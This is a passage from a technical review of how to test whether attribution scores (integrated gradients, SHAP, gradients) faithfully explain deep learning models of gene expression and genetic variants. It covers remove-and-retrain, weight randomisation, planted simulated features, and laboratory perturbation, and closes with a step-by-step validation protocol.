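Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar inputs with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, trained new models from scratch on the altered images, and measured accuracy. They trained five models at each of several levels of removal and compared the results with random removal. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. Two methods that combine the scores of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

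If the removed features differ from sample to sample, the pattern of gaps can reveal the class to the retrained model. For example, if prostate samples lose the PSA gene and liver samples lose a liver gene, the new model can recognise the tissue from which gene has been set to its average. The developers of a later test, ROAD, identified this leak and replaced retraining with filled-in values. Removing the same genes from every sample also avoids the leak. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry the map of scores is. This bias matters for images and perhaps for DNA, but not for a list of genes, which has no spatial layout to blur.

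The more basic objection is that retraining tests a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. Their own artificial example shows how the two can come apart. It has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends on the signal z, which enters only the first four features because the other 12 entries of **a** are zero. All 16 features contain the shared noise η. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, as a bad ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly when the model was not retrained. With retraining, it stayed level until those 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly given a good score to a bad ranking.

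But the original model does use those 12 features. It is a least-squares model, and the weight it gives feature i is proportional to

$$a_i-d_i\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2+0.01}$$

which is generally not zero when a_i is zero. The model uses the extra features to estimate the noise and subtract it. The ordinary deletion test was therefore right about the original model, while ROAR was right about which features carry the signal.

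For gene expression, ROAR would often fail to show whether a ranking is faithful. Almost any 800 genes were enough to classify 33 cancer types, so removing the top 100 would barely affect a retrained model's accuracy, even if the ranking were faithful. The test is practical to run on a small network. Five levels of removal, five models per level and two rankings require 50 training runs, or about eight hours at ten minutes each.

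### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation should also change if the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the new explanation with the original at each stage. They also trained models on shuffled labels and compared their explanations with the originals. The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random, so its maps couldn't have been showing what the model had learned.

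As soon as the top layers were randomized, the signed scores from integrated gradients had a rank correlation of about zero with the original signed scores. The absolute scores stayed highly correlated with the originals, because each score is a gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, and that distance doesn't depend on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* records integrated gradients as passing both tests, which is fair for signed scores but too generous for the absolute scores that biologists often use to rank genes.

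The one-layer model described earlier, in which a gene's absolute score is |w_g x_g|, shows how strong the effect can be. If s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the input values across genes, then two models with unrelated, normally distributed weights give log scores with a correlation of

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\pi^2/8}$$

With s = 2, the correlation is 0.76, although the models have nothing in common. Standardising each gene before training removes most of this similarity from a ranking averaged over patients.

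Failing the randomisation test doesn't always show that a method is unfaithful. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues showing that maps from before and after randomisation can stay misleadingly similar because some of the input's structure survives. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because its maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained model and looked different for a random one.

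*GNN-VIEW* (2026) shows how to run the test with better controls. It creates five random versions of an Earth-system model, then compares the trained model's explanation with the random models' explanations, the random explanations with one another, and both kinds with the raw input. If a gene ranking resembles average expression as closely as it resembles the random models' rankings, the similarity probably comes from the input.

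Passing is only a minimum requirement for faithfulness. A program that seeded a random number generator with the model's weights and gave each gene the next number would pass, because its ranking would change whenever the weights did, but that ranking would not explain the model's predictions.

### Planting the answer in simulated data

*XAI-Units* (2025) points out that without known correct scores, these tests can only compare one method with another. Simulation seems to solve this problem because the experimenter decides which features determine the outcome.

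Bontonou and colleagues adapted a topic model, which normally generates documents by choosing topics and then words. In their version, a sample is a document, a pathway is a topic and an RNA read is a word:

1. Fix how often each gene appears in each pathway.
2. For each sample, draw the share of each pathway from a distribution that favours the 37 pathways belonging to its class.
3. For each read, draw a pathway according to those shares, then draw a gene from that pathway.

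The test used 9,900 generated samples with 15,000 genes. Integrated gradients recovered 72% of a class's overactive genes when classes shared no pathways, whereas a random ranking would recover 2.5%.

The planted genes generated the data, but the model may have learned only some of them, so the missing 28% aren't necessarily errors. For the logistic regression, the reported sufficiency result corresponds to keeping about 10 genes, so the model could preserve its prediction with a tiny part of the planted set. In an earlier simulation, *Deep interpretability for GWAS* (2020) planted 10 causal genetic variants among 10,000 and found that the same network, trained from two starting points, could rely on different correlated variants.

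Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, worked at a much larger scale. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million variants in about 300,000 participants of the UK Biobank, a British health database. Nobody knows every variant that affects height, so the ones they counted as true were 400 artificial variants added to the real data. They built each one from the participants' measured heights. For an additive variant, they first computed

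$$z=\rho y+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$$

where y is height, e is random noise and ρ is a target correlation between 0.018 and 0.070. They then converted z into 0, 1 or 2 copies. Reynolds and Pan call these variants causal, but height stayed as measured and the variants were made to follow it. They are planted associations.

The table shows the share of each kind of planted variant that reached the top 1% of the ranking. A dominant variant has its full effect with one copy, and a recessive one needs two. An interacting variant has an effect only in combination with its partner.

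| Ranking | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy inputs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Testing each variant separately, without a network | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A random ranking would score 0.01, so integrated gradients did no better than chance on recessive variants. The methods in the first three rows were applied to the same network, so the differences between their scores come from the methods. The baseline is a likely cause. Reynolds and Pan set it to the most common genotype, and integrated gradients give a variant no score in anyone who has that genotype. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a planted dominant variant, which lowers its average score. Adding noise moves everyone off the baseline. All the methods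 gave interacting variants low scores, which are harder to interpret because the network may not have learned those variants.

To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys, made by shuffling real genotypes between people. They assumed that the top of the ranking contains as many irrelevant real variants as decoys:

$$\text{precision}=1-\frac{\text{decoys in the top }k}{\text{real variants in the top }k}$$

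For integrated gradients, the top 1% held about 2,200 decoys and 9,500 real variants, giving a precision score of 0.77. The gradient scored 0.92. This score measures how well a ranking finds variants associated with height, which isn't the same as faithfulness. If the network has overfitted and uses some decoys, a faithful explanation should rank them highly, which lowers its precision score.

To measure stability, they trained ten networks. Across these networks, a variant's score typically varied by 38% of its average for the gradient and 46% for integrated gradients. They then combined recall, precision and stability into one overall score, and the gradient ranked first with 0.66.

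Planted features can also test faithfulness if the researcher changes each one in the input, keeps the rest of the input fixed, and records whether the trained model's output changes. An attribution method is then not marked wrong for leaving out a planted feature that the model ignores. Masking the perturbed gene in the simulated regulatory network was a check of this kind.

### Altering the gene in cells

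Laboratory experiments can test claim C, that a gene causes the phenotype. A researcher reduces the gene's activity in living cells and sees whether the phenotype changes. This alone doesn't test the explanation, because the cells don't depend on the model. The researcher also has to lower the same gene's value in the model's input and record the prediction.

| | The cells change | The cells don't change |
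|---|---|---|
| **The prediction changes** | The model uses the gene, and the gene matters | The model uses the gene as a sign of the disease |
| **The prediction doesn't change** | The gene matters, but a high score for it was probably misleading | A high score for it was probably misleading |

To test a gene's attribution score, the researcher should change only that gene's input to the model. Giving the model the whole expression profile measured from cells in which the gene has been altered tests instead whether the model correctly predicts the effect of the intervention, because many other genes will also have responded.

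Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, review models that predict how cells respond to interventions. They propose four criteria for a mechanistically faithful explanation:

- Altering the proposed driver has an effect in the predicted direction.
- The explanation changes when the relevant cell state or surroundings change.
- Small changes to irrelevant features don't radically alter the explanation.
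- Researchers can challenge it with a different kind of measurement, such as cell shape or survival for a model trained on RNA.

These criteria test the model and the explanation together. If a model relies on a laboratory artefact, an accurate explanation of that model will fail the first criterion. The third can also mislead unless "irrelevant" means irrelevant to the model, because the model may use a feature that biologists consider irrelevant.

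The best example from Li, Aziz and colleagues is ProteinTalks, a study that measured proteins in cells after many different treatments. SHAP values pointed to the gene AKR1C3 as a cause of drug resistance, and an experiment that reduced its activity supported this. They stress that the SHAP values alone were not evidence of a mechanism. The experiment supports claim C for AKR1C3. It would also support claim A if lowering AKR1C3 in the model's input changed the predicted resistance.

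### Putting the tests in order

Zhou and colleagues sort their recommendations for genomic studies by effort:

| Effort | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Low (mandatory) | Use at least three attribution methods of different kinds and report their agreement; compare with random scores and shuffled sequences; choose numerical measures in advance; report results for all test samples |
| Moderate | Remove the top features, and separately keep only those features, comparing each result with random choices; repeat for confident and uncertain predictions and for different kinds of sequence |
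| High | Run laboratory experiments with positive and negative controls |

The first tier would improve most published studies, but it leaves out the only items that test faithfulness. Agreement between methods is a poor substitute for those tests, since methods can agree or disagree simply because of what they are designed to measure. A deletion test on a trained model usually takes minutes, so it belongs among the minimum requirements.

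*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* recommends checking faithfulness and stability first, then bias towards well-connected or well-studied genes, and agreement with biology last. This order makes sense for enrichment studies because a match with known genes is hard to interpret until the ranking has passed the earlier tests. The paper also advises against a composite score like Reynolds and Pan's because a strong result in one area could hide a serious weakness in another.

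| Test | Claim A: the scores report what the model uses | Claim B: the model uses established biology | Claim C: the gene causes the phenotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising the weights | Can count against it, but can't establish it | No | No |
| Deletion and insertion | Direct evidence, limited by the replacement values | Direct evidence if the researcher alters the markers themselves | No |
| Retraining without top genes | Indirect, because the model is new | Shows only whether the markers carry information that other genes lack | No |
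| Planted ground truth | Direct for the simulated model, if it uses the planted features | No | No |
| Enrichment with matched controls | Moderate evidence at best | Only if claim A holds for the markers | No |
| Altering genes in cells | Only with the model's prediction for the same change | Only with the model's prediction for the same change | Direct evidence |

In the running example, a classifier uses 12,000 genes and 6 of the 120 markers are in its top 100. A researcher could test it as follows, with illustrative results:

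1. **Fix the analysis.** Choose the baseline, the averaging method, the cut-off of 100, the marker list and the replacement values before looking at the ranking.
2. **Test the model on samples from another laboratory.** If accuracy collapses, the model may rely on an artefact. Its explanation can still be faithful, but a match with cancer genes would need another cause.
3. **Retrain it ten times.** If the top 100 changes greatly, limit the conclusions to one named model or report groups of interchangeable genes.
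4. **Randomise the weights of five copies.** Two unrelated lists of 100 genes share 0.8 genes on average. If the real list shares 40 with the random models' lists, and all six markers are among those 40, the match probably comes from the data or the architecture.
5. **Delete and insert the top 100.** Replace them with values from another patient, and do the same for 999 random sets of 100 genes with similar expression and variance. Suppose the average cancer probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 for the top 100 and to 0.93 for a typical random set. This supports claim A for the list as a whole. If the two falls were similar, the researcher should stop here, because there would be no evidence that the ranking is faithful.
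6. **Delete and insert the six markers as a group.** If deleting them lowers the probability only to 0.94 and inserting them barely raises it, the model relies mostly on the other 94 genes. The overlap is then poor support for claim B, whatever its p-value.
7. **Run the enrichment test.** Compare the six overlaps with matched random genes and with models trained on shuffled labels. Report these results alongside the hypergeometric p-value of 0.0005.
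8. **Alter genes in cells.** Draw ten genes at random from the top 100 and ten from lower in the ranking, and register the choice. Compare the effect of each change in the cells with the model's prediction for the same change, and publish all 20 results.
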